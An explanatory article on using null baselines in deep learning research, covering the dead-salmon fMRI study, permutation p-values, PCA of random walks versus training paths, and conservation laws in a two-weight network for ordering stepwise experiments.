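# Null baselines in deep learning experiments: telling real effects from measurement artifacts

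## What a null baseline is and what it can rule out

Deep learning is the training of artificial neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Much of what researchers know about how these networks learn comes from experiments in which they train a network, compute some quantity from it and report a pattern. To check such a result, they can run exactly the same measurement on a null baseline, a setting built so that the effect under study is absent. If a pattern still appears there, the effect cannot be its cause.

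The best-known null baseline comes from *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009), which scanned a dead salmon with functional MRI, a method that tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. The researchers showed the salmon photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They then used an analysis that was common at the time, testing each small cube (voxel) of the image for a difference between photographs and rest, and keeping those that passed at p < 0.001 with a minimum cluster size of three voxels. Sixteen of 8,064 voxels passed, several of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity.

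At a threshold of p < 0.001, pure noise passes a single test about one time in a thousand, so 8,064 tests of noise should yield about eight passes. The analysis had also smoothed the image, which blends neighbouring voxels, so chance passes tend to form clumps that look like a brain region. Bennett and colleagues then applied two standard corrections for the number of tests. One limits the chance of getting any false positives (tests that signal an effect where there is none), and the other limits their expected share among the findings. No voxel passed under either correction, even at the very lenient level of 0.25.

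An estimator is a procedure that turns finite data into a number representing some quantity. In the salmon example, the estimator was the whole sequence of steps from smoothing to thresholding. A measurement artifact, such as the salmon's "active" region, is a reported effect that the measurement method produced and that would appear even if the real effect were absent.

Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Go Figure*, argue that the study criticised analyses that skip the correction, though people often take it to show that brain scanning is unreliable. The original data are lost, so they scanned a second dead salmon and got the same result. Many analyses did skip the correction. In the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues counted 193 of 260 relevant papers in *NeuroImage* in 2008 that had applied it, and 9 of 42 posters at one conference session. *The Dead Salmons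 of AI Interpretability*, a 2025 paper, extends the argument to AI, with randomly initialised networks in place of the fish.

### How a network learns

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss, a single number that is high when the network's outputs on the training data are wrong and low when they are right. The gradient lists the loss's slope with respect to each weight, and a small enough step against it lowers the loss. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. Computing the gradient on all the data at every step takes too much computation, so practitioners use a minibatch, a small random sample of the data. The minibatch gradient equals the full gradient plus a random error, called minibatch noise. The typical size of this noise shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so a batch a hundred times larger has a tenth of the noise.

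Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the simplest update rule. With w for a weight and g for its minibatch gradient, each step is w ← w − ηg. Momentum replaces g with a decaying sum of past gradients, v ← μv + g, so gradients that keep the same sign build up and those that alternate cancel. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, m of its gradient and s of the gradient's square, and steps by roughly ηm/√s. A weight with a steady gradient of 0.001 and one with a steady gradient of 10 therefore both move by about η per step. The experimenter chooses among many such rules. *AdamX* (2026) proposes a new one and compares it with ten others, including AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the division by √s.

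The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, one for each pair of weights, and it describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. A small step along one of its eigenvectors changes the gradient only along that eigenvector, and the matching eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss in that direction.

### Where false findings come from

False findings about training have three main sources: the estimator, the optimizer and minibatch noise. The examples that follow are invented.

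Suppose a researcher fits an ordinary linear regression on 50 inputs to measure how well the activity of 40 neurons explains some property of those inputs, and the fit explains 82% of the variance. With 40 predictors and 50 data points, a regression explains 40/49 of the variance on average, or about 82%, even when the predictors are pure noise, so the fitting procedure alone can account for the entire result.

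Another team notices that all layers of its network change at nearly the same speed during training and attributes this to the architecture. But the team trained the network with Adam, whose update rule evens out step sizes. When the same network is trained with SGD, its first layer changes much more slowly than its last. The equal speeds were real and reproducible, but they came from the optimizer.

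A third team trains until the loss is flat, finds that the weights keep moving for another 10,000 steps, and concludes that the optimizer is still searching for better solutions. But with 32 examples per batch, gradient noise moves the weights at every step, even when there is nothing left to learn. If the team repeats those steps using the gradient on all the data and the weights stay put, then noise caused the original movement.

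Minibatch noise can also affect the measurement. A team that estimates the gradient's length from one small batch will get a number well above zero even where the full gradient is exactly zero. So knowing the source of a false finding is not enough to identify what is wrong with the report.

### Three verdicts on a reported effect

A reported effect can hold up under testing, turn out to be a measurement artifact, or turn out to be misattributed, meaning that it occurs in the trained network but has a different cause than the one credited. Different comparisons support these conclusions.

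To test whether a result is a measurement artifact, an experimenter can change the measurement while keeping the network fixed, or remove the supposed effect while keeping the measurement fixed. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), which attempts to reproduce a published model called LeWorldModel, gives an example of the first approach. The reproduced network looked much worse in evaluation than in training. Such a gap usually means that a network has failed to generalise to new data, but here both the data and the mode in which the network ran had changed. The mode mattered because the network used batch normalisation, whose layers rescale their inputs by a mean and a variance taken from the current minibatch in training mode and from stored running averages in evaluation mode. In two comparisons that varied the factors separately, switching the mode moved the result by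 1.15 and 4.59, while switching the data moved it by 0.010 and 0.0002. The stored averages had lagged behind the weights, and recomputing them from 100 to 200 training batches closed the gap without changing any weights.

Better measurement of a real effect will not show what caused it, so checking for misattribution needs a different comparison. The researcher has to change the suspected cause and hold everything else fixed. To test whether the optimizer is responsible, for example, the researcher changes the optimizer but keeps the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) presents this as a protocol of minimal interventions on paired runs, with results reported as an average difference and its uncertainty over repeated runs. It limits its causal claims to the training set-ups and timescales studied, which is sensible because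 an effect caused by Adam in one network may not be caused by Adam in another.

An effect is provisionally credible if it persists through changes that should remove an artifact. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) compares architectures by the gap it uses to judge early stopping, the practice of halting training before the loss reaches its minimum. Larger deep models showed a smaller gap. The baseline runs used SGD with a form of momentum, so that choice could have caused the difference. Halving the learning rate didn't change the ordering of the architectures, nor did raising the batch size from 128 to 1,024, dropping momentum, or switching to Adam. This is good evidence against the optimizer and batch size as explanations, but changing the optimizer can't reveal a fault in how the gap is computed.

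A reported effect can also be partly real and partly a measurement artifact. In grokking, a network fits its training data early but does well on new data only much later, often in a sudden jump. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, cite earlier work finding that much of the striking appearance comes from plotting accuracy, and that plots of the loss are less remarkable. So the delay can be real even if the suddenness is partly an artifact of the chosen measure.

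### Reading the result at the baseline

If the measurement gives a clearly non-zero result at the null baseline, either the setting is not truly null or the pipeline can produce such a result by itself. Results from the same pipeline in other settings are suspect until someone finds out which, though the effect may still be present there.

Shen and Li (2026), in *Published Unlearning Numbers Move Per Checkpoint*, audited networks from which other researchers had tried to remove the influence of some training data, a procedure known as machine unlearning. Their test recomputes the stored batch-normalisation averages without changing the weights, then measures how much the published accuracies change. As a control, they used the original network, before any unlearning. Its accuracy should have barely changed, but it fell by 2.55 percentage points.

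Tests of every combination of the two possible causes, the rule for accumulating the averages and the way the images were prepared, showed that the image preparation was responsible. The control lost 2.550 or 2.583 points, depending on the rule, when images were prepared as for evaluation, but only 0.077 or 0.150 when they were prepared as for training. Correcting the problem reduced the largest average shift from 5.02 points to 2.47, so about half of the originally reported effect remained.

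Subtracting the baseline's reading from the real one, instead of finding the fault, can make the error larger. In Shen and Li's figures, one unlearned network shifted by +4.130 under the faulty procedure and +2.827 under the repaired one. Subtracting the control's −2.550 from the faulty reading would have given +6.680, further from the repaired value, because the fault did not add the same amount to every network.

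A baseline result of zero is harder to interpret. It shows that this pipeline, in this setting, did not produce the effect when no real effect was present. Epidemiologists have thought about this longer than machine learning researchers because they routinely use negative controls, such as an outcome that the drug under study cannot cause. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) describes two conditions for a control meant to detect bias. The causal link must be absent, and the control must be open to the same biases as the real comparison. People tend to check the first condition and assume the second. In a review cited in the paper, 4.3% of 184 papers with negative controls explained why the biases should be shared.

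A null baseline can rule out only artifacts whose causes are present in it. The salmon, for example, did not breathe or move its head, so a clean scan of it cannot rule out false signs of thought caused by breathing or head movement.

Bots and colleagues give two further reasons why a zero may be misleading. The control may lack power, the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size when it is present, or two biases in opposite directions may cancel out. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a statistics guide for engineers, warns that a non-significant result is consistent with both no difference and too few runs to detect one. So it recommends defining "zero" before the run by setting the largest difference that would count as none, and then requiring the whole confidence interval to fall inside that margin.

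One clean null result doesn't show how often a pipeline produces false positives. In *Cluster failure*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016) ran 3 million random group analyses on scans of people at rest, using methods meant to give a false positive in at most 5% of analyses. Methods that tested single voxels stayed within that limit. Common methods that tested whole clusters by size exceeded it, even though they also corrected for multiple tests. A reply, *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, argued that the failure was limited to analyses that used a low threshold for forming clusters. *Cluster failure revisited* describes a further dispute over whether scans of resting brains are null data at all.

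Even when a null baseline includes all the relevant biases, has enough statistical power, and gives a result of zero, researchers can still attribute a real effect to the wrong cause. In the invented Adam example, the equal layer speeds would pass any test of the estimator because they were real. To find their cause, the researcher has to go beyond the null baseline by adding the ingredients of the real case one at a time and checking when the effect appears.

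### How this differs from an ablation

Machine learning researchers more often work in the other direction, by ablation. They start from the complete system, remove one component, and measure again. Allen Newell named the method in 1975 by analogy with biology, according to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). Ablation shows which components are worth keeping in the system people intend to use. A null baseline may be very different from that system, which is a drawback.

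But an ablation presupposes that the effect it measures exists. In the earlier regression with 40 neurons and 50 inputs, the fit still explains about 82% of the variance after the network's normalisation layers or momentum are removed. In a table, these results would look like proof of a robust effect. Ablation can also miss the role of redundant components. If either of two components is enough to produce an effect, removing just one changes nothing, so neither appears to contribute.

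The engineers' guide also counts a design as ablation if it starts from a baseline and adds components one by one. This is similar to the procedure described here, but the guide's baseline is an ordinary competing method. That method may already show some of the effect, and it is measured with the same possibly faulty instrument as everything after it. With a null baseline, the researcher knows what the first measurement should be, and can stop and fix the instrument if the result is different.

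## Building a setting where the effect cannot occur

A null baseline needs a reason why the effect is absent, which can come from mathematics or from how the experimenter made the data, labels or weights. These options leave different parts of the original experiment unchanged, so they test different explanations for the result.

| Null baseline | What stays the same | What it removes | Question it answers |
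|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem | The real network, data and training | Nothing: the mathematics already forbids the effect | Does the pipeline report something impossible? |
| Data from a known process | The size of the data and any features built in on purpose | Everything else about the real case | Would a simple process give the same reading? |
| Permutation null | Every item and every label | The pairing between them | Is the relation stronger than chance pairing gives? |
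| Random-weight null | The architecture and the inputs | Everything learned in training | What does training add? |
| Frozen weights | The weights, the data stream and the logging | Learning during the run | How much apparent change occurs without learning? |
| Same model twice | Everything | Any difference between the two models compared | How far apart can identical models appear? |

When a theorem rules out an effect, the experimenter can check for artifacts without altering the real experiment. In an ordinary layer, for example, swapping two hidden units together with all their connections leaves the network's output unchanged. If every unit's starting weights come from the same distribution, unit 3 has no systematic advantage over unit 300 at any point in training, under SGD or Adam. If a plot averaged over many runs shows low-numbered units learning faster by more than sampling error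 can explain, the code has a fault. The rotation symmetry of transformers (the architecture behind most language models) and the conservation laws of gradient descent with very small steps can serve the same purpose.

Using data from a known process gives the experimenter more freedom to choose which features of the real case to include and which to leave out. The random walk below has as many steps as a training run but no preferred direction.

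Shuffling is even easier. In the earlier regression example, shuffling the property's values among the inputs would destroy any real relation between them but leave the 82% roughly unchanged. But shuffling also removes uninteresting relations. If the dog photographs in a dataset are brighter than the cat photographs, a measure that tracks only brightness will score higher on the real labels than on shuffled ones.

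A null model with random weights still passes on information about its inputs, so it often measures well above zero. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists milder variants, such as re-randomising one block of layers or using a partly trained network, and recommends reporting which one was used because each tests something different. An experimenter can freeze the weights by setting the learning rate to zero when the claim is about change over time, or run the same model through the pipeline twice when the claim is about differences between models.

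### Comparing one score with many null runs

Shuffled labels and random weights give a different score on every draw, so the experimenter needs many null runs. Suppose there are B of them, and b of their scores are at least as large as the observed one. The Monte Carlo p-value is

p = (1 + b)/(B + 1).

The added 1 follows from a ranking argument. If there is no effect, the observed score is one more draw from the null distribution, so it is equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking. The probability that b or fewer null scores match or beat it is therefore (b + 1)/(B + 1). For shuffles, *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives another reason to add 1, which is that the unshuffled arrangement is one of the possible permutations and so belongs in the count.

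Many people use b/B instead because it estimates how often the null does this well, but Phipson and Smyth (2010) show in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* that it gives too many false positives. With 20 null runs and a threshold of 0.05, a result passes when b is 0 or 1, which happens by chance in 2 cases out of 21, or 9.5% of the time. The problem gets worse with more tests. In their example, a study computes b/B for 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 genes will get a p-value of exactly zero, and no correction for multiple tests will raise those p-values above zero.

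With the correct formula, 20 null runs can't give a p-value below 1/21, or about 0.048, however far the observed score lies above the null scores. The result passes at 0.05 only if it beats all 20. Nineteen runs are enough, since 1/20 is exactly 0.05, and *Gumbel based p-value approximations for spatial scan statistics* recommends numbers such as 19, 99 or 999 because they make the false-positive rate exactly 5%. A researcher who tests 12 layers separately, and divides the threshold by 12 to correct for this, needs at least 239 null runs before any layer can pass. Doing a single test on the highest score across the layers in each run, real and null alike, needs fewer null runs.

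A small p-value is grounds for rejecting only the null that produced the null scores. It is also a poor measure of the effect's size, so the null scores should appear next to the observed score.

### What a random walk looks like under PCA

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a cloud of points spreads out most. To apply it to training, a researcher saves the weights n times and treats each saved copy, or checkpoint, as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. PCA first subtracts the average point from every point (centring). The first component is the direction along which the points vary most. The second is the direction at right angles to the first along which they vary most, and so on.

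When researchers apply PCA to real training runs, the first two components often hold most of the variance, out of millions of possible dimensions. Whether this is evidence that training happens in a small, special subspace depends on what PCA gives for a path with no structure. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) works out that baseline.

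The null is a random walk x_t = x_{t−1} + ξ_t, where the steps ξ_t are independent, average to zero and have a typical length of 1. If the number of dimensions is much larger than the number of steps n, any two steps are almost exactly at right angles, and all the steps have nearly the same length. The dot product of the positions at times s and t is then approximately the number of steps they share, which is the smaller of s and t. PCA depends only on these dot products, so it gives nearly the same result for every such walk.

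What remains is to find the eigenvectors of an n × n matrix. Apart from one corner, the inverse of the matrix of dot products has 2 on the diagonal and −1 on either side of it. Multiplying by this inverse takes differences of differences, an operation that rescales waves without changing their shape. After centring, and for large n, the eigenvectors are the waves cos(πkt/n) for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The inverse rescales wave k by 2[1 − cos(πk/n)], which is close to π²k²/n² when k is small. Inverting back, the variance in component k is about n²/(π²k²). Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, dividing by the total gives

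share of component k = 6/(π²k²).

The first component therefore holds 61% of the variance, and the first two together hold 76%. The first twelve hold about 95%, even if the walk has millions of dimensions.

The waves also determine the shape of the plots. Along component k, the walk's position over time is a cosine with k half-waves. Plotting one component against another gives a Lissajous curve, the figure a point traces when it swings at a different rate in each direction. For the first two components, the curve is a parabola. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched the predicted shares and curves, and the shares still matched when the noise was stronger in some directions than in others.

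Real training has momentum and a loss that pulls the weights towards a minimum, so Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein added both to the random walk. Momentum doesn't change each component's share of the variance in a very long walk, but in a shorter one it moves variance towards the first components. They modelled the pull with an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, x_t = (1 − α)x_{t−1} + ξ_t, where α sets the strength of the pull. Starting at the minimum, this process behaves like a free walk for roughly 1/(α(2 − α)) steps, or about 500 when α is 0.001. After that it wanders at a fixed distance from the minimum, and the variance spreads more evenly over the components. If the curvature differs between directions, the process behaves like a free walk for longest in the flattest ones, which come to dominate the PCA.

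They then compared two real training runs, one of a linear model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and one of ResNet-50, an image network with about 25 million weights, on the larger ImageNet collection for 150,000 steps. They recorded every step in windows at the start, middle and end of each run. The linear model's path began more directed than a random walk. By the middle of training, its components' shares had flattened, apart from the first, and looked more like those of the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. ResNet-50 matched a random walk except that its first component was too large, particularly near the end, as in a walk with a steady drift. Its plots were almost the same Lissajous curves as the random walk's.

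A training path that looks low-dimensional under PCA isn't evidence of structure by itself, because a random walk looks low-dimensional too. Only the excess over a random walk can count as evidence, such as ResNet-50's oversized first component. A match with a random walk also doesn't show that training was undirected. ResNet-50 reached 71% accuracy on held-out images, even though most of the PCA of its training path looked like noise.

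### A reported backbone in transformer training

Xu (2026) reported in *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* that a single direction, called the backbone, captures 60–80% of a transformer's movement away from its starting weights. Within individual blocks of layers, the leading direction captured 78–81%. Xu attributes the backbone to the optimizer, AdamW. The transformer had 51 million weights and trained for 10,000 steps on short stories mixed with a small retrieval task, with a checkpoint every 200 steps.

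The 61% from the previous example is the wrong comparison here because Xu deliberately leaves out the centring step, arguing that it would remove the steady drift the analysis is meant to detect. Each point is instead the displacement from the start. The paper reports no random-walk control for the share.

Neither paper includes the calculation of variance shares for an uncentred walk. Without centring, the eigenvectors are sin((k − ½)πt/n), the variance in component k is about n²/(π²(k − ½)²), and the total variance is n²/2. Component k's share is then 8/(π²(2k − 1)²). For the first component this is 8/π², or 81%, and 50 checkpoints are enough to reach that figure. A walk with no drift would therefore produce a backbone as dominant as the one reported.

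The same approach gives null values for other measurements in the paper. Some of its analyses rescale every displacement to length 1 before the PCA, which lowers the first component's share for the walk to about 69%. Others compare the first component with the movement between neighbouring checkpoints. The walk figures in the table are new calculations for steps of equal size, except the last, which is Xu's.

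| Measurement | AdamW run | Driftless walk |
|---|---|---|
| First component, raw displacements | 78–81% | 81% |
| First component, displacements rescaled to length 1 | 71–72% | 69% |
| Second component, displacements rescaled to length 1 | 12% | 13% |
| Cosine between early 200-step updates and the first component | 0.15–0.32 | 0.19–0.20 |
| Cosine between the main directions before and after step 4,000 | 0.32 | 0 |
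| Largest singular value of the updates in a ten-checkpoint window, divided by the second largest | 2.17 on average | about 1 |

Much of the paper's argument about mechanism depends on the cosine between updates and the first component. Updates accumulated over 200 steps align with the backbone, but single minibatch gradients barely do, and Xu concludes that the optimizer creates the direction by adding up weak but consistent signals. But the first component of any path is a weighted sum of that path's own steps, so the steps must align with it to some extent. In a driftless walk with 50 checkpoints, the cosine starts at √(2/50), or 0.20, and falls slowly towards zero. A random step that is not part of the path would have a cosine near zero. The contrast between gradients and updates therefore appears even without a consistent signal, although the run's peak of 0.32 is higher than the walk's.

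These matches don't show that the run was a random walk. The run's learning rate rose for 1,500 steps and then decayed, and its weight decay was strong. Both would change the random walk's figures, so agreement to within a point or two is partly luck. A fair null baseline would use the run's own step sizes.

The optimizer comparison is harder to interpret than the abstract suggests. According to the abstract, replacing AdamW with forms of SGD eliminates the structure, but between steps 600 and 2,000 the first component's share was 61.5% under AdamW and 100% under SGD, with or without momentum. By this measure, SGD makes the path more one-dimensional and AdamW adds movement in other directions, as the body of the paper acknowledges. Plain SGD also barely learned. Its training set-up capped the gradient's length at 1 and the learning rate at 0.001, so the gradients could have moved the weights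 by at most 1.4 units over those 1,400 steps, but the weights moved 40.2 units. Almost all of that movement must have come from weight decay, which on its own moves the weights in a straight line.

Xu also varied β₂, which controls how slowly Adam's running average of squared gradients changes. As β₂ fell from 0.99 to 0, the first component's share fell from 69% to 53% for rescaled displacements but stayed between 79% and 83% for raw displacements. So β₂ does affect the path, but it hardly changes how much one direction dominates the raw path. At β₂ = 0, the network failed to learn the retrieval task at all.

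The last two rows of the table are better evidence of structure than the large first component in the paper's headline, which needs no special explanation. In a driftless walk, the directions of movement before and after step 4,000 would be unrelated, and the updates within a window would have nearly equal singular values. The run also reversed along its backbone around step 5,100, whereas a walk's steps keep the same sign on their first component. These differences are good evidence that the path was not a driftless walk, but their cause is less clear. Weight decay pulls towards zero in both halves of training and could supply some of the shared direction.

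### Two papers that included the walk

A companion paper, *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Xu, 2026), did run a random-walk null. It used centred PCA on the attention weights of small transformers learning modular arithmetic. The first component held 68–83% of the variance, 5 to 20 standard deviations above the random-walk baseline. This comparison supports a low-dimensional path much more strongly than a high share of variance alone would.

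The grokking paper's second null uses random subspaces. Xu measured how much the weights differ when two minibatch steps are taken in one order rather than the other. The part of this difference perpendicular to the path's leading components made up 1.000 of its length, to within numerical precision. But those components span at most 24 of about 290,000 dimensions, so a random vector would also give 1.000. When Xu substituted random subspaces of the same size, the real one captured 1.8 to 2.9 times as much of the difference as they did. The difference is therefore less perpendicular to the path than expected by chance, although the abstract calls it predominantly orthogonal "even relative to random baselines".

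*Progressive Cramming* (2026), a paper on compressing text into fewer input units for language models, matched its null more closely to the data. It shuffled the step sizes from each real path, pointed each step in a random direction and added the steps up to make a new path. It then counted the components needed to hold 99% of the variance. For a model with 135 million weights, the real path needed 13.1 and the null 14.7, so a random walk reproduced most of the apparent simplicity. For a model with 8 billion weights, the real path needed 82.8 and the null 51.3, so the real path was more complex than a random walk, even though it looked low-dimensional in the raw figure.

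### Checking the guarantee

The null has to go through exactly the same processing as the real data. The formula gives 61% with centring and 81% without it. Comparing the backbone's 79% for the whole network with the centred 61% would therefore show a spurious excess of 18 points.

Whether a shuffle gives a useful null depends on which relations it breaks. Phipson and Smyth note that permutation tests assume independent observations from a single distribution when there is no effect. Checkpoints violate this assumption because each one includes all the steps before it. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 checkpoints and wants a permutation null for the share of variance explained by the first principal component. Shuffling the order of the checkpoints doesn't change the PCA result, so every null score equals the observed one and p is always 1. Shuffling each weight's values over time, separately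 from the other weights, breaks too many relations. Neighbouring checkpoints no longer resemble each other, the null share drops to about 0.1%, and even a driftless random walk looks highly structured by comparison.

A better null for steady drift flips the sign of each whole step at random and adds the steps up again. This preserves the size and timing of every step and removes only the tendency of steps to continue in the same direction. It also preserves any axis along which the noise is unusually strong, so it can't test for such an axis.

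Shuffling labels can make the null scores too low when items come in groups. If a dataset has ten photographs of each object, shuffling the labels photograph by photograph breaks the link between photographs and labels, but it also gives photographs of the same object different labels. Shuffling the labels object by object avoids this because all ten photographs of an object still share a label.

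A theorem holds only under its conditions, but the experimenter can often test how much violating them matters. The random-walk formula applies when there are far more dimensions than steps. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein couldn't run PCA on all 25 million weights of ResNet-50, so they first projected them at random into 30,000 dimensions, still 20 times the 1,500 steps in each window. The experimenter can check both the formula and the code by running the same analysis on a simulated walk with the same number of steps and dimensions. For a law that is exact only with infinitely small steps, the experimenter can repeat the run with half the learning rate and twice as many steps. A deviation caused by step size should shrink. If it stays the same, either the law doesn't cover this network or the measurement is faulty.

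## Adding one change at a time

Once a null baseline gives the expected reading, the researcher can start turning it into the real case. In a stepwise sequence, each run keeps the previous run's settings and adds one change. The increment, or difference between consecutive readings, shows the effect of that change in the presence of all the earlier ones. Researchers can easily forget that the earlier changes are still present, and may then blame the wrong change.

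### The procedure

The researcher first lists every difference between the null baseline and the real case. Comparing the two configuration files reveals most of them, such as differences in learning rate, batch size, optimizer and weight decay. Others are in the state that a run carries from one step to the next. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* lists Adam's running averages, the order in which examples arrive, and image-augmentation settings that change during training. Two runs with identical configuration files still differ if one resumes from a checkpoint with Adam's running averages and the other resets them.

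Changes on the list whose effects can be predicted mathematically should come early, because a measured increment that differs from the prediction exposes a fault in the code. The suspected cause can go first, to test whether it produces the effect by itself, or last, to test whether the effect appears without it.

The runs need the same starting weights and data order, but setting one random seed doesn't guarantee this. Dropout, for example, switches off random units during training, so adding it uses up random numbers and can change every later shuffle of the data. Using separate random-number generators for the starting weights, the data order and everything else prevents this. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* also recommends publishing fingerprints of the data order and the optimizer's stored state, so that others can check what two runs shared. If a change affects the step size,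 the runs should cover the same training time (the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps), not the same number of steps.

Matched runs can still diverge because some GPU operations give slightly different results each time, and these small differences can grow over thousands of steps. The researcher therefore repeats each stage with several seeds and compares the average paired difference with its spread. Repeating a run with the same seed shows how much the results vary when nothing is changed.

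### A network with two weights

A researcher can work out every increment by hand in the network f(x) = u·v·x. The loss depends on the weights u and v only through their product uv. If g is the derivative of the loss with respect to uv, then the loss has derivative gv with respect to u and gu with respect to v.

The null baseline is gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. The weights move at the rates du/dt = −gv and dv/dt = −gu. For the quantity Q = u² − v², this gives

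dQ/dt = 2u(−gv) − 2v(−gu) = 0.

Q therefore stays exactly constant for any data and any loss, even though u and v change as the network learns. This is a conservation law. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures*, introduce their theory with the same network and show that Q is essentially the only quantity that gradient flow conserves for every dataset. If Q drifts in a real run, something that gradient flow leaves out must be causing the drift.

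One such thing is the finite step. A step of size η replaces u with u − ηgv and v with v − ηgu. In the new value of u² − v², the terms containing ηguv cancel, which leaves

Q → (1 − η²g²)Q.

Weight decay of strength λ also multiplies both weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, so the multiplier of Q becomes (1 − ηλ)² − η²g². Minibatch noise replaces g with an estimate that has mean g and variance σ². The mean of the squared estimate is g² + σ², so g² becomes g² + σ² in the mean multiplier.

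Suppose u = 2, v = 1, g = 1 and η = 0.1, so Q starts at 3. One noise-free step gives u = 1.9 and v = 0.8, and Q falls to 3.61 − 0.64 = 2.97. If the minibatch estimate of g has variance 4, the average multiplier is 1 − 0.01 × 5 = 0.95, and Q falls to 2.85 on average.

Individual runs can differ considerably from that average. Suppose the estimate is −1 for half of the minibatches and 3 for the other half, which gives the required mean of 1 and variance of 4. Q then falls to 2.97 in half of the runs, exactly as in the noise-free run, and to 2.73 in the other half. A researcher who did only one run and got 2.97 would conclude that noise has no effect.

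The same example shows why the runs need matching minibatches. Adding weight decay with λ = 0.1 to the noisy run lowers Q by 0.0597 for either kind of minibatch, so one matched pair is enough to measure the increment. If the two runs draw their minibatches independently, the difference can range from −0.30 to +0.18, and weight decay appears to raise Q a quarter of the time. Matching minibatches helps less in longer runs of larger networks, where g depends on all the earlier steps.

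### How the order decides the blame

A researcher can study noise without finite steps by splitting each step into many tiny ones on the same minibatch. The conservation law holds for any dataset, and a minibatch is a small dataset, so Q stays at 3 however noisy the estimates are. The table gives the average Q after a training time of 0.1 for every combination of the three changes, with λ = 0.1 for weight decay.

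| Weight decay | Minibatch noise | Q with infinitely small steps | Q with one step of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 3.000 | 2.970 |
| No | Yes | 3.000 | 2.850 |
| Yes | No | 2.941 | 2.910 |
| Yes | Yes | 2.941 | 2.790 |

Suppose one researcher adds finite steps and then noise. The increments are −0.03 for the steps and −0.12 for the noise, so noise seems to cause 80% of the drift. Another researcher adds noise first and measures increments of zero for the noise and −0.15 for the steps, so noise seems to cause none of it. Both measured correctly, and their sequences have the same starting value and the same final value.

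Noise changes Q only when the steps are finite. Statisticians call this an interaction, and adding the changes in a different order can't divide a joint effect between its causes. The first researcher can say that adding noise to training with steps of 0.1 lowers Q by 0.12, but the data don't support the claim that noise causes most of the drift. The same problem arises when researchers ask whether minibatch noise explains the gap between Adam and SGD, or which difference in set-up made two scaling laws conflict.

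Weight decay hardly interacts with the step size here. It lowers Q by 0.059 with infinitely small steps and by 0.060 with one step of 0.1, so it matters little when in the sequence a researcher adds it. *Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) proves that every conservation law without weight decay has a counterpart with it. In the two-weight network, the counterpart is Q multiplied by e^(2λt). Multiplying the reading of 2.941 by this factor removes the effect of weight decay and gives 3.

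The conclusion about noise also depends on how a theory represents it. *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (2025) treats training as a continuous process with random kicks, and finds that the noise makes conserved quantities drift systematically. This seems to contradict the table, but models of this kind usually make the size of the kicks proportional to √η, where η is the step size, so the drift still depends on the step size. For the two-weight network, such a model gives an extra drift of dQ/dt = −ησ²Q. Over a training time of 0.1, this drift is about −0.12, the same as the noise increment with finite steps, and it vanishes as η goes to zero.

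### Drift that smaller steps don't remove

Changing the optimizer can break the law even in continuous time. Marcotte and colleagues study a simplified Adam that uses the full gradient and no running averages. It divides each slope by its own size, which leaves only the sign, so every weight moves at the same speed.

With u = 2, v = 1 and g = 1, both weights fall at speed 1, and dQ/dt = −2u + 2v = −2. After a training time of 0.1, the weights are 1.9 and 0.9, so Q has fallen from 3 to 2.80. One step of 0.1 gives the same result as a hundred steps of 0.001. With ordinary gradient steps, however, halving the step size and doubling the number of steps roughly halves the drift, from 0.03 to 0.015.

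Sign-based updates do conserve |u| − |v|, which stays at 1 in this example. But Marcotte and colleagues found no conservation laws when they searched for them in larger two-layer linear networks under the same updates. A researcher training a network with Adam will probably need a different kind of null baseline.

### One at a time or every combination

A stepwise sequence that adds four changes, such as finite steps, minibatch noise, weight decay and momentum, takes five runs: one for the null baseline and one after each addition. A full factorial design runs every combination, which takes 2⁴ = 16 runs but shows every interaction, including those among three or four changes.

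If runs vary independently from seed to seed, the stepwise sequence needs more runs than the factorial design to reach the same precision. In the factorial design, all 16 runs contribute to the estimate for each change, eight with the change and eight without it. If each run has variance s², the difference between the two averages has variance s²/4. The difference between single runs at neighbouring stages of the stepwise sequence has variance 2s², eight times as large. Matching the factorial design's precision therefore takes eight repeats of each of the five stages, or 40 runs. Matched seeds reduce this disadvantage because they cancel much of the variation that neighbouring runs share.

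The factorial average can also mislead. In the table, noise lowers Q by 0.12 in the two comparisons with finite steps and has no effect in the other two. The average effect is −0.06, which matches none of the four comparisons. The researcher should therefore look at the separate combinations before reporting an average.

A check that takes less compute is to run the sequence forwards, then again with the changes added in reverse order. The two sequences share their first and last runs, so four changes need only eight runs. If a change's increment clearly differs between the two orders, it interacts with at least one other change, and the researcher can then run every combination of the few changes involved. Two interactions in opposite directions could still cancel out, and this check would miss them.

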